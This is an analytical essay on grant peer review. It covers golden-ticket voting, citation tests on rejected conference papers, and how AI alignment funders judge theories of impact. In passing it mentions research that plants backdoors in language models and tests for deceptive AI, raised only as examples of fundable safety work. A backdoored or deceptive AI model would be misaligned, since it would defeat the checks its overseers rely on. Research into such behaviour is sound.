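Most funders average reviewers' scores to decide which proposals to fund. A few also use golden tickets, which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters of golden tickets believe that averaging hides useful information. The most direct test so far used papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The papers with the best average scores received more citations than those with one enthusiastic reviewer, which did no better than papers chosen by lottery.

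### The case for golden tickets, premise by premise

Some rejected proposals do have a strong supporter on the panel. Wang found that in part of one Swiss National Science Foundation call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

Averaging puts proposals with a lone supporter at a disadvantage, because a few low scores outweigh one high score. Critics may have even more influence than their effect on the average. *Choose Your Moments* cites a finding by Jerrim and de Vries (2020) that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were good. Part of that drop is due to averaging, because a bad score lowers the mean.

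The harder premise to establish is that the lone supporter is right more often than the average score implies. The supporter's enthusiasm has to predict something about impact that the average does not. Disagreement among reviewers and the later success of some rejected projects are not enough to show this.

Golden tickets must also do better than other uses of the same money. A funder that can afford ten more grants could instead fund the ten proposals just below the funding line.

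A small model shows when the lone supporter's opinion should count for more. Suppose the true quality of proposals averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 2. Single reviewers' scores then correlate at 0.2, as in the Norwegian data. Proposal X gets scores of +3, −1 and −1, and proposal Y gets +0.5 from all three reviewers. If everything follows bell curves, the best estimate of a proposal's quality is:

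estimated quality = sum of (score / error²) / (1 + sum of (1 / error²))

where "error" is each reviewer's standard deviation of error. For X, this gives 0.25 / 1.75 = 0.14. For Y, it gives 0.375 / 1.75 = 0.21. Y is the better bet even though nobody loves it. When all the reviewers are equally accurate, only the average matters, and most of the supporter's enthusiasm for X is luck.

If X's supporter is a specialist whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for X becomes (3 − 0.25 − 0.25) / (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0. The estimate for Y, with the same specialist on its panel, is 0.3, so X is much the better choice. But if the specialist is one of X's two critics, the estimate for X falls to −0.2.

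A golden ticket therefore makes sense if the reviewers who use it know more than the colleagues they overrule. This is plausible, because reviewers close to a topic predicted citations better than others did in the Novo Nordisk data. But every reviewer gets a ticket, and reviewers who are wrong can be as enthusiastic as those who are well informed.

### How the Villum Foundation uses its decisive vote

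The best-known golden ticket is the "decisive vote" at the Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder of technical and natural science. The foundation first made these Villum Experiment awards in 2017, according to *New Research Project*, Aarhus University's announcement of a study of the scheme. Researchers can apply for up to 2 million Danish kroner over up to two years. The foundation sends each anonymous proposal to three members of a panel of 21 scientists who have no connection to Danish research.

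Reviewers for the Villum Foundation (Villum Fonden) independently score proposals for originality, impact and how well they suit the program. On the 2022 review sheet, the last criterion favored ideas that were unlikely to fit a conventional program. The foundation ranks the proposals by their scores and moves those with a decisive vote to the top.

Each reviewer for the Villum Experiment can cast one decisive vote. According to the Villum Foundation, consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive. The foundation commits only to "strive" to fund every proposal that gets a decisive vote, according to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, and under earlier rules the board could turn one down if it had strong arguments.

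The scheme makes about 50 grants a year, so 21 reviewers could decide about 40% of them. The real effect is probably smaller, because reviewers will sometimes vote for a proposal that would have won anyway. This is especially likely at Villum, where they vote without discussing the proposals with each other. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* calls this a "postal" wildcard, as opposed to a "panel" wildcard, which reviewers use after hearing their colleagues' views. Reviewers with a panel wildcard can avoid using it on a proposal that would win anyway, but they may be too embarrassed to back one that everyone else has just criticized.

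Villum has used the decisive vote for nine years, but there is no published evidence on whether the projects it selects do better than others. According to Wang, the one published study of the scheme used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceive risk.

Feliciani sees no way around the main obstacle, which is that few projects win funding only because of a wildcard. If there were ten such projects a year, and their citations varied as much as those of R01 grants, a study would need about 60 of them and 60 comparison projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that they typically received twice as many citations. That would take six years of awards, plus time for citations to accumulate. Detecting a 50% advantage would take about 180 wildcard projects, or 18 years of awards. A larger comparison group would shorten both periods, but by no more than half.

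### The National Science Foundation's plans

According to Wang, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) outlined a similar rule in 2023 through its technology directorate. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes a Metascience Unit to test new ways of funding research, including golden tickets "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". The passage gives no budget for the trial and doesn't specify how many tickets each reviewer would get, when reviewers would use them, or what the agency would compare the results with.

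The same request would cut the NSF's funding by 54%. The agency would make 2,100 research grants in fiscal year 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). Congress rejected a similar cut the year before. If this one went through, each golden ticket would take up a larger share of the agency's budget.

The metascience office does not seem to depend on that request. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an NSF memo issued in September 2026 included the new office among several changes to the agency's grantmaking. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), the official performing the director's duties, promised to strengthen the agency's ability to "measure, learn from, and improve" how it evaluates science. A trial of golden tickets would fit that aim if the NSF also funded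 some runners-up for comparison.

### What happened to 10,625 rejected papers

Wang tested the premise about lone supporters on the rejected International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) papers mentioned earlier. The sample excludes papers from 2020, when reviewers used a different scale, and papers with fewer than two scores. Most papers had three to five reviewers.

The test asks which rejected papers the conference should have added if it had a few more places. Wang compared four ways of ranking them:

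- Average score.
- Highest score, which looks only at the most favorable reviewer.
- Score variance, which puts the papers with the most disagreement first.
- Minority support, which measures the gap between the best score and the second best, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. This is the closest match to a golden ticket.

Three invented papers show how the rules differ, ignoring the adjustment for the average.

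| Paper | Scores | Average | Highest | Variance | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.7 | 4 |
| B | 7, 7, 1 | 5 | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by average score puts proposal C first, which all reviewers like moderately. Ranking by variance puts B first, which has two supporters and a harsh critic. Ranking by highest score or by minority support puts A first, which has one enthusiastic reviewer.

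Wang measured each paper's impact by its citation percentile among all papers submitted that year, with 100 as the best. The main analysis counted citations over two years. The table shows how far the papers chosen by each rule were above or below the result expected from a lottery among the rejected papers. Extra places are given as a percentage of the papers accepted that year.

| Ranking rule | 1% more places | 2% | 5% | 10% |
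|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.0 | +6.6 |
| Highest score | +9.2 | +8.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| Score variance | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Minority support | +3.8 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

With 10% more places, or 686 papers, choosing by average score beat choosing by minority support by 7.75 citation percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The rejected papers' citation percentiles had a standard deviation of 26.3 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a paper chosen by average score would be more cited than one chosen for minority support about 58% of the time. That advantage is modest for any one paper but useful to a conference or funder that makes hundreds of choices. With a three-year citation window, the advantage grew to 12.15 points.

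The highest-score rule relies on a single enthusiastic reviewer, as golden tickets do, but its success may not be evidence for them, because papers with a very high top score also tend to have a good average. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that was predictable from the average and the number of reviewers, the rule did 1.3 points worse than a lottery, a difference that chance could easily explain.

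Wang also ran a comparison that does not depend on ranking, pairing rejected papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had any reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. Among the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with such a supporter did 0.17 points better (−2.60 to 2.76). One simple use of golden tickets would be to break ties between proposals with equal averages, and this comparison found no clear benefit from having a supporter.

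Wang concludes that, with 10% more places, choosing by minority support was equivalent to a lottery to within five percentile points. However, Wang set that margin after seeing preliminary results, and a three-point margin would not have supported the conclusion. With 1% more places, minority support could have done anything from 7 points worse than a lottery to 10 points better. The evidence that the average score did better than minority support is stronger, because the advantage appears in every sample and citation window that Wang tried with 10% more places.

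### How far the result carries over to grants

A golden ticket is meant for ideas that look doubtful because nobody has tested them, but ICLR reviewers read finished papers, whose authors had already tested their ideas. If lone supporters are best at spotting promise in untested ideas, the conference data would miss much of their value. However, the conference data include what happened to rejected work, which grant data almost never do.

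Nobody at the conference used a golden ticket, either, so Wang inferred support from scores. A reviewer with one ticket must choose among many proposals, and may draw on knowledge that a score does not capture. A reviewer who scores everything generously will often look like a lone supporter, and Wang could not correct for this because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. This may not matter much, since few of the Norwegian reviewers were consistently lenient. The scores may also include changes made during discussion, so Wang may have missed some early supporters who then lowered their scores.

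Citation data are missing for 30% of the rejected papers, mostly from 2022 onward. Of the 686 papers chosen for minority support, 231 have no known outcome. Those 231 would have to average about 18 percentile points above the typical rejected paper from their year for minority support to beat the lottery by five points. That seems unlikely, but Wang could not rule it out. An audit of 150 papers with no matching publication record found a published or preprint version of eight, no candidate for 35 and an uncertain match for the other 107. The missing data probably do not explain the main result, because the average score's advantage over minority support grew to 11 points when Wang dropped the 2023 and 2024 conferences, which are missing the most data.

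The most important limit is that an average citation percentile is a poor measure of breakthroughs. A paper with 20,000 citations and one with 2,000 could both be at the 99th percentile. If three of the 455 minority-support papers with known outcomes had been landmarks at the 100th percentile instead of papers at the 50th, the group's average would be only a third of a point higher. Supporters of golden tickets mostly hope to catch such rare successes and accept many failures to do so. Wang's test shows that lone support is a poor way to raise typical citations, but it cannot show whether lone support finds more landmarks.

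### Disagreement as a signal in its own right

Some reformers would reward disagreement, whether the dissenting reviewer supports or opposes the proposal, reasoning that a proposal that divides experts may be bolder than one they all find acceptable. Gallo and Schmaling found that reviewers disagree more about risky projects. But disagreement is an unreliable sign of novelty. Across 49 journals, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

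Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) tested whether disagreement among reviewers predicts a grant's impact. They used the 227 funded biomedical projects that Gallo and colleagues had studied in 2014, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation and the range of reviewers' scores. Neither predicted citations. This is weak evidence that disagreement doesn't predict impact, because a sample of 227 would detect a correlation of 0.09, the size found between NIH scores and citations, only about one time in four. The sample also probably left out many of the proposals that had one supporter and several critics, since it included only funded projects.

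The conference data include such cases, with mixed results. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that ICLR papers with more inconsistent scores received more citations, even among rejected papers. In Wang's data, ranking by variance beat ranking by minority support by about three percentile points when there were 10% more places. It also beat the lottery in the three-year window, but not clearly in the full two-year sample, and it did worse than the average score throughout. Variance may beat minority support partly because it also picks papers like B in the table, which have two supporters and one hostile critic and which a golden ticket is not designed to pick.

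### Program directors who favor disputed proposals

The closest example to a golden ticket that has outcome data comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology. Its program directors read the reviews but choose projects themselves. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about more and proposals that reviewers called creative. The resulting portfolio showed no significant loss in short-term project performance.

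This is encouraging for funders that want to take risks without getting weaker results. But a lack of significantly worse results doesn't show a benefit, and short-term performance may be a poor guide to projects chosen for their long-run promise. The directors also had more information than the spread of the scores. They could read why the reviewers disagreed and decide which side was right, much as NIH program officers do when they fund a grant out of order, whereas a reviewer with a golden ticket has taken a side from the start.

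### What scientists say they would fund

*Choose Your Moments*, by the economists Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, reports an experiment on how scientists would use reviewer disagreement if they made the funding decisions. The 313 scientists who completed the main experiment had all won NIH grants. Each ranked four projects in each of four rounds. Every project had the title and abstract of a real grant but a made-up set of thirty scores, shown with their average and spread. Because the scores were assigned at random, differences between the projects could not explain participants' preferences for certain scores.

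The participants cared most about the average. An average one standard deviation higher made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, from a baseline of 33%. Among projects with the same average, they preferred those with more disagreement. One standard deviation more variance made a project 1.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about a tenth of the effect of the average. Participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower on the nine-point scale for one extra unit of variance.

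For example, two of the invented projects averaged 6.3, on a scale reversed so that 9 was best, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. They would tie in a ranking by average score, but in a ranking by the scientists' preferences, the project with the lower variance would be at the 44th percentile of all the projects and the one with the higher variance at the 63rd.

Carson and colleagues found that scientists who worked closer to a project's topic were more willing to fund it when other reviewers disagreed about it, while disagreement hardly mattered to those far from the topic. This partly answers the worry that specialists are too conservative, although specialists in Boudreau's competition were harsher on proposals near their own field.

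The results do not specifically support golden tickets. Participants gave praise and criticism about equal weight: replacing a middling score of 5 with a 9 helped a project about as much as replacing it with a 1 hurt it. They also did not especially favor projects that split reviewers into two camps. Carson and colleagues conclude that scientists value healthy disagreement in general, and that lone enthusiasts do not explain the preference.

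A separate group of 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one because of a budget cut. The projects they dropped tended to have more variance than those they kept. When the budget grew instead, they did not favor high-variance projects for the extra place. Reviewers may therefore become more cautious after budget cuts without becoming bolder when budgets grow. If real panels behave the same way, an agency that cut its grants as sharply as the NSF's request proposes would have more reason to set aside some money for risky work.

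Carson and colleagues also applied the scientists' preferences to the made-up scores from their own experiment and to three sets of expert scores from earlier studies. Using variance as well as the average changed about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% with the preferences of scientists closer to the topic. They suggest a cautious version of the rule, using variance only to break ties. Ties are common when few reviewers score each proposal. In Pier and colleagues' experiment with 25 applications, five projects near the top had the same average.

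The experiment shows what scientists would like funders to do, but it did not measure research outcomes, so it cannot show that they are right. Only about 9% of the people contacted took part in either study, and those who did may be unusually interested in reform. Choosing a divisive project is also easier in a survey than at a funding agency, where staff would have to explain a failure. Together with Wang's results on variance, the evidence suggests that a tie-breaking rule is popular, would probably do little harm and might help slightly.

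### Averages of several reviewers

The average score has an advantage over a single reviewer's score partly because individual errors cancel out. Sorrell and colleagues (2018) compared 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications with the funding board's final decisions. The average score predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer's score, and using more than four reviewers added little. The board had read the reviews, so its decisions are much easier to predict than research results.

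In 2014 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and the citations those papers had received seven years later. They also traced rejected papers to where they were later published, and among these, better scores went with more citations.

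Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Range restriction could explain part of this pattern. If scores and citations correlated at 0.2 among all submissions, and the conference accepted the quarter with the best scores, the correlation among accepted papers would be only about 0.1. The finding for rejected papers agrees with Wang's. At both conferences, the average score was still informative among rejected papers, so a committee with extra places had good reason to accept the highest-scoring of them.

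### Authors' rankings of their own work

Authors know their work better than any reviewer does, but asking them to score it gives them a reason to exaggerate. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su and colleagues, 2025) used rankings instead, because an author who ranks several papers cannot claim that they are all the best. More than 1,300 authors at a leading machine-learning conference ranked their own submissions from best to worst.

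More than a year later, the papers that authors had ranked highest had about twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest, and the authors' rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. If citations vary as much as they do among R01 grants, a twofold difference means that an author's highest-ranked paper would be cited more than their lowest-ranked one about 64% of the time. By the same method, an R01 scored ten percentile points better than another would be cited more only 53% of the time.

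The comparison favors the authors in some ways. They may put more effort into promoting their favorite papers, such as by giving more talks, which would bring those papers extra citations whatever their quality. They also ranked papers whose results they already knew, while an applicant ranking proposals would have to guess how each project will turn out.

Authors' rankings also compare only one person's papers with each other, so a funder would still need reviewers to choose between applicants. A ranking is no help when an applicant has only one idea. A funder could ask each applicant to rank two or three short proposals, then have reviewers judge the top one. But applicants who know how the funder will use their ranking may put first the project that is hardest to fund elsewhere, or the one they think reviewers will like, instead of the one they believe in most.

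## What the evidence says about judging alignment projects from written justifications

Funders of AI alignment research also choose among written proposals, and most of them want a theory of impact, an explanation of how the project would make AI safer. The weak link between NIH scores and citations gives these funders good reason to distrust fine rankings of strong proposals. It also seems to support critics who doubt that theories of impact help, but it gives funders much less reason to stop asking for them. Nobody seems to have tested how well theories of impact predict results, or whether the judgment that would replace them predicts any better.

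### What alignment funders ask for

MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, reports in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 research areas. Applicants first wrote a 300-word expression of interest. If staff liked it, they asked for research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, a short video call was usually the only other step.

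Staff wrote much of the theory of impact themselves. They described two dangers: AI agents near human level that develop goals nobody intended, and superintelligent systems that defeat today's safety techniques. They warned applicants that proposals might have to be connected to these dangers, but published no scoring scale. They set a high bar for three areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so some of the most novel ideas had to meet the highest standard.

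The funder's call for work on AI governance, meaning laws and company policies rather than technical alignment, was more explicit. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, lists "theory of change" (another name for a theory of impact) first among six criteria. Staff ask whether the project has a plausible strategy for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe and whether the planned activities follow from that strategy. The applicant's track record and strategic judgment come next. Staff weigh the criteria "holistically", much as NIH reviewers do when they set an overall score.

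The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to early-stage projects, mostly on risks from AI, uses something closer to an NIH score. According to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time and had earlier been between 2.0 and 2.5. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million.

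Those scores would be hard to check against results even if the fund published them. Managers mostly try to judge whether an application reaches the threshold, and they score less precisely when the answer is obvious. A project at +4.5 may therefore be no better than one at +3.5, and comparing scores with later impact would understate how well the managers' real opinions predict it.

Grantmakers from the same fund launched the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund in December 2023, according to the ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring scale and a preference for applicants with a clear theory of impact, though the managers will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think the project is good enough.

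The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the most formal process of the group. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the 2025 round asks for up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, along with five earlier pieces of relevant research. Reviewers consider whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The applicant's "pathways for impact" are judged under the actionable criterion.

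Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the revised proposals, and each funder may also score them by its own criteria. In February 2026, AISI announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

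### How earlier grants turned out

As of October 2026, no alignment funder seems to have published its scores alongside what the projects later achieved. The closest substitute is an outside check, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the projects had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and compared the results with what one might have expected when the fund made the grant.

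| Result compared with expectations | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

On these figures, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. The share would be 74% if all six projects with little information did too. Sempere put the success rate lower, at 30% to 40%, and found it disappointing, but thought it might suit a fund that deliberately backs long shots. The six grants with little information averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, and some of their recipients turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find.

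Sempere's check was quick by design, and it left out five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest. It also cannot show whether the fund chose well. A fund that expected little from its grantees would do well on this check, and Sempere had neither the fund's scores nor any information about rejected applicants.

Even with the scores, a researcher could reliably detect a correlation between scores and results in the 17 grants Sempere could assess only if it were above about 0.6. They would need about 970 grants with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, the size found among funded R01s. That is almost four years of awards at the fund's 2022–23 pace.

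Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This fits the evidence from biomedical funders that an applicant's record helps predict results. It also suggests that people work unpaid until they have something to show, which not everyone can afford.

One of the successes shows how hard it is to measure impact in this field. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views each when he won the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the project more successful than expected, and the ARM Fund counts its team's early support for Miles among its better grants. But views are only the first step toward impact. Sempere wrote that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors,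 or change society more broadly, and nobody had measured that.

Outsiders now have less information about grants. The chair who took over the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* pushing to end mandatory public reports on grants. EA Funds, which runs the fund, lets applicants choose whether it writes a public report about them. This may attract good applicants who want privacy, but it prevents anyone from repeating Sempere's evaluation on a full set of grants. Sempere also kept the verdicts on individual grants private, partly because a public failure could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk.

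AISI reviews each project's final report to see whether it achieved the agreed outcomes. This will identify projects that don't deliver, but a team can complete every experiment it promised without making any AI system safer.

### The case against requiring a theory of impact

The argument from peer review research to alignment funding has four steps:

1. Scores of written proposals predict later impact weakly.
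2. Alignment funders judge proposals in the same way.
3. A written theory of impact is therefore a poor guide to which projects will matter.
4. Funders should therefore not insist on one.

One critic, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, writes in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, "I wouldn’t bet on any current alignment proposal", but believes the field is advancing because scientists often build on ideas that looked unpromising. Copernicus's model of the planets, for example, at first predicted their positions less accurately than the older Earth-centered model, so a funder that demanded better predictions would have rejected it. Physicists have also learned a great deal by pursuing questions that interested them, with no practical use in mind.

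Historical examples are less persuasive than they look, because people remember the unpromising ideas that worked and forget those that failed. The case of Copernicus shows that people applying an explicit standard can reject a great idea. To show that funders would do better without the standard, we would also need to know how many bad ideas it helped them reject.

Defenders of explicit theories of impact worry more about work that misses the problem. The ARM Fund prefers applicants with "a concrete vision" of how their projects would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Alignment projects can also do harm, so the fund's managers try to screen out work that would greatly speed up AI progress, leaving less time for safety research, or that could make dangerous systems look safe. Reviewers will find these risks harder to notice if they never see how a project is supposed to help.

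### How much a weak score is worth

The first step of the argument holds for strong proposals but less so for a whole pool of applicants. Suppose a funder has money for the best-scored 10% of applications. If scores follow a bell curve, this group's average score is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the projects' eventual value also follows a bell curve and correlates with scores at r, the group's average value is 1.755 × r standard deviations above the mean.

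The correlation of about 0.09 among funded R01s gives a gain of 0.16 standard deviations. The rough estimate of 0.4 for all NIH applicants, which could be off by 0.2 in either direction, gives 0.70. The lower figure better fits a panel choosing among already screened proposals, such as AISI's second stage, or Long-Term Future Fund applications near the threshold, while the higher figure better fits the first reading of an open call. EA Funds encourages people to apply even if they are unsure whether they are eligible, so its applications probably vary widely in quality.

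Screening alone would capture most of the larger gain. If a funder rejected the lowest-scoring 80% of applications and drew lots among the rest, its grants would average 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 80% of the gain from funding the top 10% by score. A funder therefore has good reason to read every application even if it believes its scores are nearly useless for choosing between two good ones.

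Bell curves are a poor description of research, though, because a few projects usually produce much of the value. Suppose instead that value is lognormal, as we assumed for citations, and that scores correlate with the logarithm of value at r. The average value of the chosen projects, as a multiple of what a lottery among all applicants would achieve, is then:

multiple = Φ(rσ − 1.28) / 0.1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of value, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. R01 citations have a σ of about 1.36, so the best tenth of projects produces about half of all citations. With r = 0.4, the multiple is Φ(0.54 − 1.28) / 0.1, or about 2.3. The value of alignment projects may be more unequal. With a σ of 2.5, the best tenth would produce almost 90% of the value.

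| Correlation of scores with value | Gain if value follows a bell curve (standard deviations) | Multiple of a lottery's results if value is as unequal as R01 citations | Multiple if value is much more unequal | Chance of funding the best project out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 38% |

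The more projects differ in value, the more a funder gains from even a weak score. But if scores have a correlation of 0.4 with project value, a funder that picks 10 projects out of 100 will still miss the best one 62% of the time. When most of the value comes from a few projects, a small fund's results also depend heavily on luck, so a few disappointing years are weak evidence of how well it chooses.

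The last three columns are based on the assumption that scores work as well for extraordinary projects as for ordinary ones. If reviewers mark down the most novel proposals, as some of the evidence suggests, and the best alignment projects are among them, the gains will be smaller. The correlations also come from biomedical research, where impact was measured by citations. Nobody knows the correlation for alignment research, and it could be close to zero.

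### Where alignment funders differ from NIH panels

The second step is only partly true. The Long-Term Future Fund's average score and threshold look a lot like an NIH score and funding line, and every funder described here relies on experts who read a written plan. But the funders also differ in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

Alignment funders often use fewer readers than the NIH. One manager's score may decide a Long-Term Future Fund application, whereas an R01 application has at least three assigned reviewers and a panel that votes. In the earlier example, single reviewers' scores correlate with each other at 0.2 and their shared opinion correlates with impact at 0.6. One reader's score then correlates with impact at 0.27, and the average of three readers' scores at 0.39. With one reader, the top 10% of applications by score would have an average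 impact 0.47 standard deviations above the mean of all applications. With three readers, the gain would be 0.69.

Adding readers helps less if they influence one another. At the ARM Fund, the other managers can read the first manager's assessment before they score the application, so they may anchor on it. Some readers may also be new to grantmaking. MATS offers fellows the chance to help lead grant investigations at Coefficient Giving as "flexible junior grantmakers", with a mentor.

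Alignment funders talk to applicants more than R01 reviewers do. Coefficient Giving's staff hold calls with applicants, and AISI's sponsors work with them for a month, whereas R01 reviewers judge only the written application. A conversation lets a grantmaker ask about the weakest part of a plan, but it can also give charming applicants an advantage. None of the alignment funders has published evidence on which effect is larger.

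Alignment grantmakers may also work closer to the topics they judge. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 research areas were biased toward areas its evaluators knew. In the Danish foundation's data, experts close to a topic predicted citations much better than other reviewers, though they may have overrated work in their own area.

The largest difference is that alignment funders have no agreed measure of success, not even one as rough as citations. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, its managers try to judge whether a grant is a good use of limited money according to their own "subjective worldviews". Two managers who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive may score the same project differently even if they agree on everything the researchers will do. Averaging their scores combines conflicting forecasts, and there will be no outcome data soon to show which forecast was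 right.

Alignment researchers can test some ideas faster than biologists can. In its call, Open Philanthropy mentions experiments in which researchers plant a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, in a language model and check whether standard safety techniques find or remove it. A team might learn within months whether a new technique works on such a model. A funder could use results like these to decide which projects to continue, relying less on its first impression.

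A rough calculation shows how much funding projects in stages could help. Suppose a funder starts the best-scored 20% of applications, using scores that correlate with value at 0.2. A few months later, it keeps the half with the best early results, which correlate with value at 0.6. The first choice raises the average value of the chosen projects by 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 standard deviations, and the second adds about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, for a total of 0.76. Choosing the top 10% by proposal scores alone would raise it by 0.35. The 0.6 is a guess, and the funder would have to pay for a few months of work on the projects it drops.

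Two of the funders already work partly this way. AISI normally pays its grantees monthly, after they report on their milestones. Coefficient Giving's governance program usually starts a new grantee with one or two years of support and considers renewal once it has more evidence.

However, early results test only the start of a theory of impact. A technique that finds a backdoor planted by researchers may miss a flaw that arises during ordinary training, and AI developers may never adopt the technique. A funder that follows early results too closely could favor projects that are easy to test.

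### The theory of impact is only part of a proposal

An R01 score reflects the importance of the problem, the methods, the preliminary data and the applicant's record. Studies of separate criterion scores have found that reviewers give methods about twice as much weight as potential impact. If overall scores predict impact poorly, reviewers could therefore be bad at judging methods, importance, or both.

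There is little evidence on judgments of a project's importance alone, but it supports the critics. In the Dutch experiment described earlier, pairs of panelists who had both read the full proposals agreed on which one would be more useful to society and the economy only 52.6% of the time, barely more often than by guessing. If that is typical, reviewers' judgments of usefulness are very noisy. But the applicants all worked in the social sciences and humanities, and many may have had little to say about practical uses.

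A theory of impact is also fragile because it depends on several claims all being true. In the earlier example of a test for deceptive AI, suppose one reviewer thinks the test has a 50% chance of working, that developers would then have a 40% chance of using it before release, and that they would have a 50% chance of holding back a model that failed. The project's chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. A more hopeful reviewer who says 80%, 70% and 80% gets about 45%. Moderate disagreement about each step makes the second reviewer's estimate more than four times the first's.

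Removing the theory of impact from the form would not remove this disagreement. Reviewers would still have to judge whether developers will use the test, but without seeing the applicant's reasons or noticing that their disagreement depends on it. If the applicant writes out each step, the funder can see that adoption is the weakest one and ask a few developers whether they would run such a test. Their answers could improve the decision more than another overall score would.

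Written justifications, like scores, may be most useful for screening out the weakest proposals. It may be impossible to rank two good theories of impact, but a reviewer can often tell when a project has no believable route to making AI safer. As with scores, this benefit is mostly inferred rather than observed.

A language model can now write a plausible theory of impact for almost any project, so a fluent one is weaker evidence that the applicant has thought carefully. Funders that follow up with a call or work with applicants on their proposals can more easily notice when an applicant cannot defend the text.

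### Whether unwritten judgment does better

The fourth step needs evidence that funders would choose better without written theories of impact. Evidence that judgments based on written justifications predict impact poorly isn't enough, because the alternative could predict it even less well.

Research taste is the main candidate for what written justifications may leave out. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Experienced scientists plausibly know more than they can explain. Machine-learning authors, for example, predicted the citations of their own papers better than reviewers did, but those papers were already finished. Program directors at the US energy agency ARPA-E chose projects that divided reviewers without a clear loss in short-term performance,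 but they had read the reviewers' written arguments first.

A Long-Term Future Fund grant shows that a grantmaker can trust a researcher without accepting their theory of impact. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, TurnTrout quotes Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, on why he supported TurnTrout's research on impact measures (here, ways to limit an AI system's side effects). Habryka thought the work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. But he endorsed the process TurnTrout had followed, and he considered it necessary that other researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work.

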